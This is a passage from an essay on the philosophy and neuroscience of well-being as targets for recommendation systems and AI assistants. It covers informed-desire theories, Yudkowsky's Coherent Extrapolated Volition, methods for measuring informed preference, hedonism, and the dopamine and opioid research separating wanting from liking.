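Peter Railton's *Facts and Values* (1986) avoids this by treating the informed self as an adviser. On this account, a person's good is what a fully and vividly informed version of them, free of errors in reasoning, would want their actual self to want. In another paper from the same year, Railton describes Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill abroad and craves a glass of milk because it is familiar. He is dehydrated, and milk would make him worse. An informed Lonnie would want his actual self to want clear fluids.

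The adviser has to wish the person well, and information alone doesn't guarantee that. As Heathwood points out, an idealized Griffin might find the real Griffin's ignorance pathetic and feel only contempt. Stipulating that the adviser aims only at the person's good would make the definition circular, because it would use the idea of a person's good to define that same idea.

David Lewis's version depends less on factual information than on imagination. In *Dispositional theories of value*, Lewis (1999) counts something as a value exactly when we would tend to value it in ideal conditions. Nolan (2021) explains in *What Would Lewis Do?* that valuing something here means desiring to desire it, and that the ideal conditions are those of imaginative acquaintance, in which a person imagines as fully as possible what having it would be like. Who counts as "we" can vary, and a speaker whose dispositions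 differ enough from other people's may be speaking only for himself.

### Five questions for a designer

Lewis lists five questions that his definition raises, and anyone using informed desire as a target has to answer all of them. The answers below are one possible set for the feed.

| Question | A possible answer for the feed | Why the answer matters |
|---|---|---|
| What attitude counts? | Choosing it for a given evening | Asking what she would want to want brings in second-order desire and mixes this premise with endorsement |
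| Toward what kind of thing? | An hour of watching, compared with an hour-long call | Asked about "the feed" in general, she may answer about the company that runs it |
| Under what conditions? | She has seen what she watched last month and what it displaced, and has tried a week without it | Nobody could give her every fact |
| Whose attitude? | Hers | Studying people like her is cheaper, but it yields their answer |
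| Is the link between the attitude and her good a definition? | No, her informed choice is evidence of what is good for her | If it is a definition, her informed choice can't be wrong |

Lewis treats the link between value and informed desire as a matter of definition, so he has to consider whether different things would have been valuable if people had been differently disposed. He answers that the theory does not quite imply this, "but it comes too close for comfort". Software raises the same problem. If a system could turn the woman into someone who, fully informed, would still choose six hours of video a night, a designer who accepts the definition would have trouble explaining why that would be wrong.

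### Coherent extrapolated volition

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) is an early attempt to write such a premise for AI. It is about what goal designers should give a hypothetical machine powerful enough to reshape the world.

The argument begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky gives several reasons why handing over box A doesn't help Fred. Fred would be happier opening box B. If he gets box A, he will later wish he had chosen box B. He would also have asked for box B if he had known where the diamond was. These reasons correspond to enjoyment, retrospective endorsement and informed desire. Fred's case is easier than most because all three favour box B.

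Under the full proposal, the machine would work out what everyone would wish "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had "grown up farther together". It would then act where those wishes agree. A strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might block a weak and confused one held by 60%, so a majority would not always be enough.

Yudkowsky's proposal adds a form of endorsement to informed desire, because it also refers to the people we wish we were. In another of the paper's examples, Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is doing it to protect others, but he actually hates Steve. Fred also believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill, and he would be horrified by the plan if he felt less hatred. Yudkowsky therefore leaves the killing out of Fred's extrapolated wishes, even though Fred has no false belief about a box in this example.

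Three quantities describe how an extrapolation can go wrong:

- Spread is unpredictability. Small differences in what happens to Fred could lead him to want quite different things.
- Muddle is inconsistency, as when Fred would complain about getting a banana and also about not getting one.
- Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to Fred as he is now. He would accept a short-distance result once he heard the reason, but a long-distance one would baffle him.

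Yudkowsky calls these quantities ad hoc, and the paper gives no method for computing them. It does draw a useful rule from them, that uncertainty should weaken positive instructions much faster than it weakens warnings. An 80% chance that our distant future selves will prize cheesecake for reasons we can't follow is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but a fairly good reason to stop anybody destroying the existing supply. When spread and muddle are too great, an early version of the machine should leave the problem open and call a programmer, or shut down safely, rather than guess.

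The paper sets a stricter limit for people helping each other. A friend shouldn't act on an extrapolation beyond the point where Fred would readily agree, and if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, the friend should defer to him. Yudkowsky exempts genies because, he argues, a genie that explains why a wish is dangerous and then grants it anyway has not helped. An assistant that manages someone's evenings is more like the friend. It can let the woman know who posts the videos she watches, but if she still wants to watch them, it should leave her alone.

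### Whether one mind could compare every life

Correcting one kind of mistake tends to lead to correcting another. *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* (Noggle, 1999) illustrates this with a series of cases. Cathy doesn't want a cat because she wrongly believes she is allergic, so a desire-based theory has to correct false beliefs. Dave is lonely and would love a cat but has never thought of getting one, so the theory also has to fill in missing information. Someone may believe her friends when they tell her that opera would enrich her life and still feel no desire to go until she has heard some. Someone else is too shy to enjoy performing but would find it immensely rewarding if he got over his shyness, and to account for this the theory has to correct his personality.

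That raises the question of which personality is the right one. In Noggle's example, the same philosopher might want a life of meditation after becoming more spiritual, or want to leave for an MBA after becoming more worldly. A neutral judge would have to experience each life as each version of the philosopher would, then choose between their verdicts. To rank one personality above the other, the judge would already need a view of what makes a life go well, which the theory was supposed to supply.

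Noggle credits much of this argument to Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*. A year earlier, Sobel (1994) had concluded in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that the approach was unworkable. In one of Sobel's examples, a woman would need to know what each first kiss she might have had would be like in order to compare them all. But after the first few she is no longer someone who has never kissed anyone, so she can't experience the next one as a first kiss. We could imagine erasing her memory each time and restoring everything at the end. But she would then make the comparison as a person who remembers hundreds of first kisses, and it isn't obvious why her ranking should bind someone who has had none.

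Even if such a judge were possible, an ordinary person might not care about the judge's opinion. Noggle quotes the philosopher Mark Johnston, who imagines someone responding "So what?" on hearing that an ideal observer disagrees. Desire theories appealed partly because they tied a person's good to what matters to that person, and this judge may care about very different things.

The objection is serious for someone deciding whether to emigrate, have a child or join a religious order, because each option would change the person who has to compare them. It is much less serious for the woman deciding how to spend Thursday evening, because she has watched the feed and called her friend many times and can go on doing both without becoming a different person. Informed desire should therefore be most reliable for small choices that people can repeat, which include many of the choices that current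 recommendation systems and assistants affect.

### Facts that change desires without giving reasons

Don Loeb objects to the role Brandt gave information. In Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy, facts matter because of their causal effect on desires, but a fact can affect a desire without justifying that effect.

Suppose a man who loves swimming in the sea watches real footage of drownings every evening for a month. He then no longer wants to swim, although the footage was accurate and he already knew the risk. Brandt's causal test would seem to count his love of swimming as irrational, while most people would say that the films had put him off something harmless. The test can also fail in the other direction, since a desire may be so ingrained that no amount of vivid, true information will change it, and the test would count that desire as rational only because it is hard to change.

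A defender can reply that the facts should appear in proportion. If one swim in a million ends in drowning, a representative set of films would contain 999,999 uneventful swims for each drowning, and the swimmer would probably still want to go. This corrects the distortion in this case, but it doesn't explain why a fact's effect on someone's desires should carry authority in general. To explain that, the defender needs an account of what the information is for.

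### Why a subjectivist would look past actual desires

David Enoch asks for such an account in *Why Idealize?* (2005). He directs this challenge at subjectivists, who think that things are good for people because people want them. Sobel sets out the challenge and tries to meet it in *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009).

Enoch compares idealizing desires to maintaining a watch. Charging the battery before checking the time makes sense because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the watch's reading *made* it the time, any reading would be right and charging the battery would be pointless. Similarly, if wanting something makes it good, it is hard to see why the wanting needs improvement. Correcting desires makes sense if they detect what is independently good, but a subjectivist denies that they do. Enoch suspects that idealizers start with actual desires, find that these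 give absurd results, and then patch the theory until the results look right.

Sobel replies that the facts idealization reveals are facts about the option. Someone who wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, without knowing how incompatible they are, wants the marriage as she imagines it. In a sense, she does not want the marriage she would get. Learning what that marriage would be like makes her desire a response to the actual option, and a subjectivist has good reason to prefer such desires.

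In a careful test of ice-cream flavours, for example, the organizers vary the order, have tasters cleanse their palates and make sure that everyone is about equally hungry. They do this to get an accurate judgment of how each flavour tastes, and they don't need a view about which one ought to win.

This answer seems good as far as it goes, and it gives the swimmer's defender the principle that information counts if it shows what the option would really be like. A month of drownings gives a false impression of an ordinary swim. But the principle supports less than many idealizers want. It justifies asking what people would want if they knew what an evening on the feed involves, but not obviously what they would want if they thought faster, had a better character or became the sort of people who enjoy opera. Enoch was not persuaded and replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

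A designer who treats informed desire only as evidence of what is good can avoid the dispute by accepting that information makes desires more reliable, much as charging a watch's battery helps it keep time. But what is good is then something other than informed desire, so the designer needs an independent way to tell when well-informed desires are wrong.

Another response is to leave desires as they are but count all of them. Heathwood describes someone who longs for a slice of cherry pie, unaware that he has developed a severe allergy to cherries. Eating it would satisfy one strong desire but frustrate many others, including his desires not to be ill and to go on a hike. We can therefore conclude that eating the pie is bad for him on balance without asking what an idealized version of him would want. For the feed, this would mean adding up everything the woman wants that an evening of watching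 helps or hinders. This is an attractive way to handle harmful desires, but it has more trouble with Dave, whose life would improve with a cat he has never thought of wanting. A defender could say that Dave already wants company.

### A less demanding standard

Much of the trouble comes from requiring full information. Roberto Fumagalli's *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* (2025) drops this requirement. Fumagalli distinguishes ideal preferences, which people would have with complete information and unlimited powers of thought, from informed preferences, which they can form with accurate information and considered judgement. He regards the ideal version as untenable. The informed version allows some ignorance and inconsistency, and how much information is enough may depend on the person and the choice. On that view, a woman choosing how to spend Thursday doesn't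 need to know what her life as a nun would be like for her preference to count as informed.

Some economists object that even this assumes a perfectly rational agent hidden inside each person, whose preferences would appear if errors were removed, and that psychology gives no reason to believe in one. Fumagalli replies that a preference can meet a standard of information without positing such an agent. He points to the economist Douglas Bernheim, who calls a choice a mistake when the chooser's picture of the options conflicts with information available to them and they would choose differently without that misperception. The woman's choice is a mistake in this sense if her viewing history contradicts her belief about who posts the videos and she would call her friend on seeing that history.

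Bernheim's approach doesn't determine which option is better for a person when her choices are inconsistent and no mistake explains why. For example, she might pick whichever activity appears first on the screen.

Critics also doubt that anyone can reconstruct informed preferences when different sources of evidence conflict. Fumagalli answers that researchers can often estimate a range instead of an exact value. Suppose she would pay between £4 and £9 for an evening on the feed, depending on how researchers ask, and between £11 and £14 for an evening with her friend. Researchers could then conclude that she prefers the evening with her friend, even though the exact values are uncertain. If the ranges overlapped, they could not tell which she prefers.

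Fumagalli's reply is less convincing on whether satisfying informed preferences *constitutes* a person's good. Hausman and McPherson hold that preferring something never makes it better for you, whatever conditions the preference meets. Fumagalli responds that satisfying well-informed and consistent preferences tends to serve people's welfare better than satisfying ill-informed ones, for instance by helping them reach their own goals. That is very plausible, but it is a claim about what usually follows from satisfying such preferences. Someone can accept it and still think these preferences are merely a good sign of welfare, though a good sign may well be enough for a designer.

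### Ways to measure informed desire

The most direct method is a randomized experiment. Researchers give the facts to one group, withhold them from another and compare what the two groups choose. They also need to check that the first group took the facts in. Fumagalli mentions that factual questions with verifiable answers can help, as can eye-tracking that shows whether someone looked at all the options.

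In an experiment reported in *Video Decision Support Tool for Advance Care Planning in Dementia* (2009), Angelo Volandes and colleagues asked 200 people aged 65 or over what care they would want if they developed advanced dementia. Everyone heard a description of the condition, and 94 people, assigned at random, also watched a two-minute video of a patient who had it. Of the 106 who only heard the description, 64% chose comfort care, which aims to relieve symptoms and not to prolong life, and 14% chose life-prolonging care. Of those who also saw the video, 86% chose comfort care and 4% chose life-prolonging care.

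Both groups had heard what advanced dementia does to people, so the video probably helped mainly by making it vivid. The result suggests that Sidgwick was right to ask for more than an intellectual forecast. The video group's answers were also more stable. When the researchers asked again six weeks later, 29% of those they reached in the description group had changed their minds, compared with 6% in the video group.

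Loeb's worry still applies, because the video may have upset people as well as informed them. The answers lasted six weeks, which makes a passing shock a less likely explanation, but a disturbing image can stay with someone for longer than that. The video also teaches viewers what the patient can no longer do but very little about what her days are like for her, which Sidgwick's forecast would have to include.

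Deliberation also gives people time to think and a chance to argue. A group of people who use the feed might question an expert, hear from someone who gave it up and someone who went back to it, and then each decide privately. Discussion can raise considerations that no fact sheet contained, but it can also let one confident speaker sway the group, so a comparison group should get the same facts without the discussion.

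Trial experience comes closest to the acquaintance Lewis had in mind. The woman spends one week with the feed and another calling friends, in random order, and then chooses. A week may be too short, since a novelty can be appealing for the first few days, when giving up a habit can also be hardest. A trial can also give her a new taste, and her choice is then a poor guide to what she would have wanted from information alone. And it can only include options that someone is able to provide, which is a particular problem for people who have always had few options.

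Prediction is the method that most resembles an ideal adviser. Researchers record the characteristics and choices of people who received the information, fit a model to them, and use it to estimate what someone outside the study would choose if informed. They should compare the model's accuracy with that of always predicting the most common choice. If 45% of informed people choose the feed, always predicting "not the feed" will be right 55% of the time. To test the model, researchers should write down its prediction for a new person, then inform that person and see what they choose. For one person and one small decision, they could skip the model and just tell the person the facts.

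### What two groups can show about one person

Suppose researchers randomly divide a large number of people into two groups and inform only one of them. If 60% of the uninformed group and 45% of the informed group choose option X, then information changes the minds of at least 15% of people.

Each person has two possible answers, one without the information and one with it, and the experiment observes only one of them. Many different patterns of switching would produce the same totals. These are the extremes:

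| Choice if uninformed → choice if informed | Fewest changes | Most changes |
|---|---|---|
| X → X | 45% | 5% |
| X → something else | 15% | 55% |
| Something else → X | 0% | 40% |
| Something else → something else | 40% | 0% |

In both columns, 60% choose X when uninformed and 45% choose it when informed. Between 15% and 55% of people would switch away from X, and between 15% and 95% would change their choice in either direction. A system whose only data on a user is that she chose X while uninformed can put the chance that information would change her mind between 25% (15 out of 60) and 92% (55 out of 60), a range that is nearly useless for predicting what she in particular would want.

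The same arithmetic applies to the dementia experiment. If we take its percentages at face value, the video would lead between 22% and 36% of people to switch to comfort care and up to 14% to switch away from it, so between 22% and 50% would change their answer on comfort care.

Researchers can narrow the range to exactly 15% switching by assuming that information never moves anyone *toward* X. But that assumption is about individuals, and the group totals can't confirm it.

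Dividing people into more similar groups works better. Suppose half the participants use the feed mainly to follow friends, and 90% of them choose it when uninformed and 80% when informed. The other half use it out of boredom, and 30% of them choose it when uninformed and 10% when informed. The overall figures are still 60% and 45%, but between 10% and 20% of the first half would switch away if informed, as would between 20% and 30% of the second. The share of all participants who would switch away is therefore between 15% and 25%, rather than between 15% and 55%, and the share who would change in either direction is between 15% and 35%.

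Another approach is to ask the same people before and after informing them. This shows how each person's answer changes, but some people will stick to their first answer to seem consistent, and others will change for unrelated reasons. In the dementia experiment, 29% of the people who saw no video changed their minds within six weeks. Such a study therefore needs a group that answers twice without receiving any information. It also needs a group that is asked only after being informed, to check whether the earlier question affected later answers.

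### Detecting a slanted set of facts

Any practical set of facts leaves most things out, so someone can sway people strongly without writing anything false. One accurate page about the feed could list lost sleep and calls not made, while another could list jokes worth passing on, recipes and a cousin's wedding. Whoever picks the page has a good deal of control over what readers' "informed" desire turns out to be.

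Researchers can detect slant in the information they provide by having people with opposing interests each write a page and check the other's for errors, then assigning the pages to readers at random. Suppose 30% choose the feed after reading the critics' page and 62% after reading the company's. Every statement on both pages is true, so the 32-point gap comes from the selection of facts. The researchers should then give each group the other page as well. If both groups end up near 45%, the order made little difference and the combined facts give a fairly stable result. If they end up at 35% and 57%, the page people read first still affects their choices, and neither figure can be treated as what people would want if informed.

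Both pages may still omit the same information. If neither page explains what the app does with viewing records, for example, the groups could agree perfectly without knowing something they care about. Researchers can look for such gaps by asking participants, before they read anything, what they would want to know. If the most common question has no answer on either page, the researchers should answer it and ask people to choose again.

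## Measuring enjoyment separately from wanting

Someone can know exactly what an evening on the feed involves, choose it anyway, and be faintly bored from the second video on. Giving her more facts won't help. The problem, if there is one, is that she gets so little pleasure from something she wants so much. The enjoyment premise says that a system should promote what gives a person pleasure while they have it, however strongly they are drawn to other things. The argument for promoting the feed, which scored highest on all three channels, then also needs the factual premise that she finds it pleasant.

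### Adding up pleasant moments

The argument for this premise is the argument for hedonism, which goes back at least to Plato's *Protagoras*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that pleasure seems good to most people, and that it is hard to see how anything could benefit a person who didn't enjoy it. For example, if a man owned a garden for forty years and neither he nor anyone else took any pleasure in it, the garden seems to have done him no good. Hedonism also explains why toothache is bad for people, without any theory about their goals.

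Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, valued an experience by its intensity and duration. Two centuries later, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman revived this idea as experienced utility, the pleasure or pain that an outcome brings. Decision utility is the weight someone gives that outcome when choosing. In *Dopaminergic and opioidergic regulation during anticipation and consumption*, Korb, Götzendorfer and colleagues (2020) treat the distinction between experienced and decision utility as the economic counterpart of the one between liking and wanting.

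In the version that Kahneman developed with Peter Wakker and Rakesh Sarin, the experienced utility of an episode is the sum of its moments,

U = ∫₀ᵀ u(t) dt,

where u(t) is how good or bad the person feels at time t and T is how long the episode lasts. Suppose the woman's two hours on the feed feel like a steady 2, which comes to 4 units. On another evening she calls a friend for half an hour at 6 and reads for ninety minutes at 1, which comes to 4.5.

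These sums depend on where zero is, the point at which a moment is neither pleasant nor unpleasant. If her real neutral point is one unit higher than the researcher assumed, the two evenings are worth 2 and 2.5, and the evening with the call is still better. But if the researcher had compared the two hours of feed with the half-hour call alone, the feed would have scored higher before the correction (4 to 3) and lower after it (2 to 2.5). Comparing periods of equal length avoids this problem.

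Asking people afterwards doesn't reliably recover the sum of what they felt from moment to moment. In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (1993), Kahneman and colleagues had 32 men hold one hand in painfully cold water for a minute. In another trial, the men held the other hand in equally cold water for a minute, then kept it there for thirty more seconds while the water warmed by one degree, which was still unpleasant. When asked which trial to repeat, about two-thirds chose the longer one, although it contained all the pain of the shorter trial and more. They seem to have judged each trial largely by how it ended. People might similarly overrate the time they spent on a feed if it ended with a good joke.

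Moment-to-moment pleasure can seem too narrow a basis for judging a life. Piano practice often feels tedious, but few people would call ten years of it a mistake for that reason. A hedonist can reply that the sum should include everything the practice leads to, such as the pleasure of playing well at fifty, so a researcher who measures only the practice sessions has stopped too early. This reply handles most such cases. But if someone would accept less enjoyment over her whole life in order to finish a difficult book, the hedonist has to say that finishing it leaves her worse off.

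Duration creates the opposite difficulty. In the encyclopedia's example, a soul chooses between eighty years of a fulfilling human life and the life of an oyster, which has only the faintest pleasures but can last as long as the soul likes. If the human life averages 50 units a year and the oyster's 0.01, the oyster's total is higher after 400,000 years. Some hedonists accept that the oyster's life would then be better. Anyone who finds this absurd also has reason to doubt that six hours of slight amusement outweigh half an hour of delight.

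### The experience machine

The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked, such as writing a great novel. They wouldn't know they were plugged in, and the machine would never break down. Nozick thought that plugging in for life would be a serious mistake, because people want to do certain things and be a certain way, and the machine provides only the experience of doing and being so. If he is right, two lives can contain equal pleasure and still differ in how good they are for the people living them. In a less extreme case, software might entertain a lonely woman with a convincing imitation of a friend who has stopped calling.

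Defenders of the experience machine can make it more attractive by letting its users make real choices and meet each other in a shared virtual world, but that won't satisfy people who care about the world outside. Others argue that really writing a novel is a different experience from only seeming to write one, even if the two feel the same. But if outside facts can change an experience without anyone noticing, it is hard to see why they can't also change its value directly.

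According to the encyclopedia, the strongest reply is a different one. People who chase pleasure directly tend to get less of it than people absorbed in a game or a book. Caring about real activities for their own sake is therefore a good way to enjoy life, and a hedonist should expect people to do this and be glad they do. On this account, we would recoil from the machine even if hedonism were true, so our recoiling is weak evidence against hedonism.

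This reply shows only that the intuition could be misleading. A designer who treats enjoyment as *evidence* of a person's good can give less weight to pleasure that depends on deceiving someone without settling the dispute.

### What a pleasure is

Bentham tended to think of pleasure as a kind of sensation. The usual objection is that eating a hamburger, reading Shakespeare and playing water polo don't seem to share a single feeling. Defenders of the felt-quality account compare pleasures to colours. Red and blue look different, yet both are colours, and pleasures might likewise all be pleasant while differing in every other way.

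On the rival account, an experience is a pleasure because of the person's attitude to it. In the simplest version, that attitude is wanting the experience to continue. A diver squeezing through a deep, narrow cave may want the experience to continue, though few people would call it pleasant. This version also brings hedonism very close to a desire theory. Fred Feldman distinguishes the two by using a different attitude, being pleased about something, which a person can have without wanting anything further.

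A researcher who accepts the felt-quality account should ask how pleasant the feed feels right now, while one who accepts the attitude account should ask whether the woman welcomes her current experience for its own sake. Counting how long she stays is a bad substitute, because she may keep scrolling to see the next video while caring little for the one that is playing. A better question is whether she would welcome another ten minutes just like the last ten. The two accounts can give different results, as with a runner who relishes the burning in their legs during the final mile, so a careful study would ask both questions.

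Either account has to deal with pleasures of very different kinds. Thomas Carlyle called utilitarian hedonism a "philosophy of swine" because it put animal pleasures on the same level as the enjoyment of art. John Stuart Mill answered that pleasures differ in quality as well as in intensity and duration, and that people who have known both kinds can tell which are higher. Critics reply that if nobility makes a pleasure more valuable, its value depends partly on something other than pleasantness. A hedonist could say that nobility makes the experience more pleasant, although it isn't clear how.

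Mill's test also shifts the measurement from enjoyment to informed desire, because when people who have tried both activities choose between them, their choice may reflect much more than how pleasant each one was. A hedonist who wants to keep the premises separate should have the same person rate both activities for pleasantness on one scale. The ratings will be rough, but people make comparisons like this whenever they decide which of two evenings they enjoyed more.

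### Rats that liked sugar but would not seek it

In the 1980s, most neuroscientists thought that dopamine produced the pleasure of rewards. Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge believed it too, as they recall in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (2024). Testing the idea required a sign of pleasure that didn't depend on how hard an animal works for a reward, because an animal might stop working for something it still enjoys.

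Facial reactions to taste provided a way to measure enjoyment separately from wanting. Human infants, apes and rats lick their lips or stick out their tongues at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones. *Hedonic hotspot in rat olfactory tubercle* (Murata and Berridge, 2026) describes how researchers measure these reactions in rats. They run a millilitre of sugar water into the rat's mouth through a tube over one minute, so the rat doesn't have to do anything to get it, and film its face from below. They then score the film frame by frame, counting tongue movements and paw licks as signs of liking, and gapes, head shakes and chin rubs as signs of disgust.

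Drugs that block dopamine receptors did not change the signs of liking, though they should have reduced them if dopamine caused pleasure. Berridge and colleagues then used a toxin to destroy dopamine connections. Rats that had lost 98–99% of the dopamine in the nucleus accumbens and dorsal striatum, two regions deep in the brain involved in reward and action, never ate, drank or pursued any other reward of their own accord. They still reacted to sugar water as normal rats do when it reached their mouths.

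Two further results count against the idea that these reactions were reflexes that had stopped tracking pleasure. After the researchers trained the rats to associate the sweet taste with illness, the rats gaped at it. A drug that makes food more palatable without acting on dopamine increased their signs of liking for another sweet taste. The rats' reactions still changed with the value of the taste, even though they would not cross a cage to get it.

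Conversely, stimulating the dopamine system made rats pursue and eat more food but did not increase their signs of liking it. Robinson and Berridge concluded that dopamine produces wanting and that liking depends on something else.

Researchers have since found small regions, called hedonic hotspots, where certain drugs increase the signs of liking. Murata and Berridge reported a new one in the rat's olfactory tubercle, a structure at the base of the forebrain. Injecting any of three drugs there, including one that activates opioid receptors, increased the rats' liking reactions to sugar. At a site slightly further to the side, the opioid drug weakened them. After an injection, the rats showed no such reactions until they received sugar, so the drugs probably amplified a response to the taste rather than simply triggering mouth movements.

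The hotspot in the nucleus accumbens is only about a cubic millimetre. *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger* describes experiments in which an opioid drug tripled the signs of liking when injected there. The drug had no such effect elsewhere in the surrounding area, and it reduced liking at one spot. Yet injections anywhere in that area made rats eat two to eight times as much as usual. A researcher who measured only how much the rats ate would have concluded that injections at every site made them enjoy their food more.

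These experiments show that wanting and liking can separate, at least for rats and sweet tastes. But a rat's facial expression is only indirect evidence of a feeling, and on the felt-quality account the feeling is what matters. That is one reason to study people, who can say what they feel.

### Dopamine and opioids in people

Robinson and Berridge cite human studies in which suppressing dopamine reduced how much people said they wanted rewards, including drugs, but not how much they liked them. Parkinson's disease destroys dopamine cells, and some patients seem to lose interest in everything. But such patients gave normal ratings to sugar and to chocolate and vanilla milkshakes.

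The wider evidence on Parkinson's disease is less consistent. *Link Between Anhedonia, Reward Dysfunction, and Eating Behavior* reports that between 16.5% and 70% of patients have anhedonia, a reduced capacity for pleasure, depending on who is studied and how. Depression appears to explain part of this. Of the two sugar studies in *Determinants of Sweetness Preference*, one found no difference between patients and other people, and the other found a difference only for the sweeter solutions. *A Multisensory Deficit in the Perception of Pleasantness in Parkinson's Disease* describes patients who gave less extreme ratings to both pleasant and unpleasant smells. But the disease often damages the sense of smell, so the patients may have given these ratings because the smells seemed faint to them.

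*Hedonic Deficits in Parkinson's Disease* (Loas, Duru and colleagues, 2014) compared 49 patients with 40 people who had other movement disorders. The patients did worse on one of five pleasure scales, which measured enjoyment of physical pleasures in the moment (an average of 5.67 against 4.70 out of 16, where higher scores mean less pleasure). If the scales were independent and there were no real differences, the chance of at least one result this strong (p = 0.04) would be about 18%. Most of the patients were also taking medication that partly replaces dopamine. The study is weak evidence against the claim that pleasure is entirely normal in people with Parkinson's.

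Drug experiments in healthy people allow a more direct comparison. Korb and colleagues gave 131 volunteers a dopamine blocker (amisulpride), an opioid blocker (naltrexone) or a placebo. The volunteers squeezed a handle to improve their chances of getting chocolate milk or a gentle stroke on the forearm, while electrodes recorded activity in the muscles used to smile and frown. For the milk, people squeezed at about 80% of their maximum strength on the placebo, 75% on the dopamine blocker and just under 74% on the opioid blocker, so both drugs seem to have reduced wanting.

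While receiving rewards, people on the placebo tended to smile more at the ones they liked more. This pattern reversed with the opioid blocker, as one would expect if opioids contribute to liking. The result was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.09), although a Bayesian analysis supported it.

Neither drug changed how much people said they liked the rewards. The dopamine blocker's lack of effect on these ratings doesn't prove that dopamine has nothing to do with pleasure, because the drug didn't change their ratings of wanting either. The dose was fairly low, and the ratings may not have been sensitive enough to detect its effects.

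Other results are even harder to fit into the simple division between dopamine for wanting and opioids for liking. In *Opioid antagonism modulates wanting-related frontostriatal connectivity*, Soutschek, Weber and colleagues (2021) used the same two drugs while 116 people rated everyday objects such as candles and batteries. The opioid blocker lowered the average wanting rating from 4.9 to 4.5 out of 10 and left liking at 5.2, so opioids evidently affect wanting too. The dopamine blocker had no clear effect on either rating. The study is weaker evidence about liking, because people were looking at pictures, and saying you like a candle in a picture is different from enjoying its light.

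The clearest challenge comes from music. In *Dopamine modulates the reward experiences elicited by music* (2019), 27 people listened to music in three sessions, taking a drug that increases dopamine in one, a drug that blocks it in another and a placebo in the third. The first drug increased their pleasure and motivation, and the blocker reduced both. Much of the pleasure of a song comes from waiting for the chorus, so anticipation may be part of the enjoyment. Another possible explanation is that dopamine acts through opioids. *Music, mental health, and immunity* cites evidence that strong dopamine release triggers the release of the brain's own opioids, and that opioid blockers prevent the resulting high. In a brain-imaging study, *Pleasurable music activates cerebral µ-opioid receptors*, listeners' chills were associated with opioid activity in the nucleus accumbens. Either explanation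 would allow dopamine to affect pleasure in some settings without being what pleasure consists of.

Rolls (2025), in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, argues that wanting and liking normally move together outside the laboratory. As people eat their fill of one food, they stop wanting it and their ratings of its pleasantness fall to about zero, but they still want a different food and find it pleasant. Rolls thinks the exceptions mostly involve interference with dopamine, as in some addictions.

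This correction is fair, so a strong desire for dinner is decent evidence that dinner will be enjoyable. We would need to test whether the same is true of an app's feed, because hunger fades as a person eats, whereas an app can present a new cue every few seconds.

### How three measurements can all track wanting

Dopamine neurons often respond more strongly to a cue that predicts a reward than to the reward itself. So if a researcher shows the woman the app's icon in a scanner, her striatum may respond strongly to it. Wanting also leads her to open the app repeatedly, and she feels and reports it as craving. The three channels then converge because she wants the videos, whether or not she enjoys them.

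Choices can even reflect a motivation that people can't report. Robinson and Berridge describe an experiment in which researchers flashed happy or angry faces too briefly for people to notice. The faces changed how much people wanted a drink afterwards, but not how they said they felt.

Scanning people during the reward doesn't fully solve the problem. In Soutschek's study, people tended to want the objects they liked, so their ratings of wanting and liking shared much of their variation. Activity in the striatum tracked whichever rating the analysis assigned this shared variation to. When the analysis assigned it to neither, the activity had no significant relation to either rating. A striatal signal alone therefore can't show whether it reflects wanting or liking, which is also a problem for proposals to train AI systems on activity from this region.

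By contrast, activity in the vmPFC, the usual source for the neural channel, tracked wanting even after the analysis removed everything that wanting shared with liking. A high neural score for the feed may therefore mainly reflect how much people want it.

### Measures that might detect liking

The simplest approach is to ask people during the experience. A phone could prompt the woman at random moments to rate how pleasant the last few seconds were. People seem suited to this task, since *Nuts, Energy Balance and Body Weight* says that they generally report their liking for food well but often misjudge their unconscious wanting for it. The interruptions may spoil some of the pleasure, though, and people can use the scale differently. *Sucrose Preference Test as a Measure of Anhedonic Behavior* describes depressed patients who rated strong sugar solutions as more pleasant than healthy people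 did, probably because of how they interpreted the sensation rather than how they tasted it.

Facial muscle activity doesn't depend on how someone interprets a rating scale. In Korb's study, the frowning muscle relaxed more after food that people liked more, but showed no such pattern for touch. Smiling is harder to interpret, because the smiling muscle can also contract in response to very unpleasant things and people smile to communicate. Rolls mentions that bowlers tend to smile when they look at their friends, not when they knock down the pins. A woman who watches alone and calls her friend on video would therefore probably smile more during the call, even if she enjoyed both equally.

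Drugs that block opioids can test whether a particular pleasure depends on opioids. If naltrexone made the videos less pleasant but did not change the urge to open the app, that would be good evidence that enjoyment and wanting had separated. The human studies give little reason to expect this result, since naltrexone reduced effort in one and wanting in the other. Naltrexone is also a prescription drug, so it is suitable for research on groups of volunteers but not for an assistant trying to learn about its user.

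The best candidate for a neural measure of enjoyment is activity in the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes. *Reconceptualizing anhedonia* identifies this region as a likely peak of pleasure coding in the human brain, and Rolls found that its response to a food fell along with the food's rated pleasantness. But the desire to eat also fell, so this result doesn't separate liking from wanting. Soutschek and colleagues separated the two statistically and found a link between the region and liking, but the link was barely significant (p = 0.046) and appeared only in an analysis restricted to that region. Researchers also calibrate such signals against ratings, so the signals, like the EEG decoder, can't independently confirm what people report.

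Psychologists have tried to avoid ratings by using reaction-time tests. In the Implicit Association Test, people sort words or pictures using two keys, and they should respond faster when something they like shares a key with pleasant words. Meissner, Grigutsch and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting Behavior With Implicit Measures*, report average correlations with behaviour of 0.14 and 0.27 from two reviews. A measure of liking can be sound even if it predicts behaviour poorly, because people don't always pursue what they enjoy. A more serious problem is that people can sort by any feature the items share, including familiarity, which would favour the feed.

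For now, ratings given during the experience are probably the best option for a system that serves one person, with facial measures as a partial check. The earlier example might continue as follows, with the person's original wanting ratings beside the average of twenty pleasantness ratings taken during each activity.

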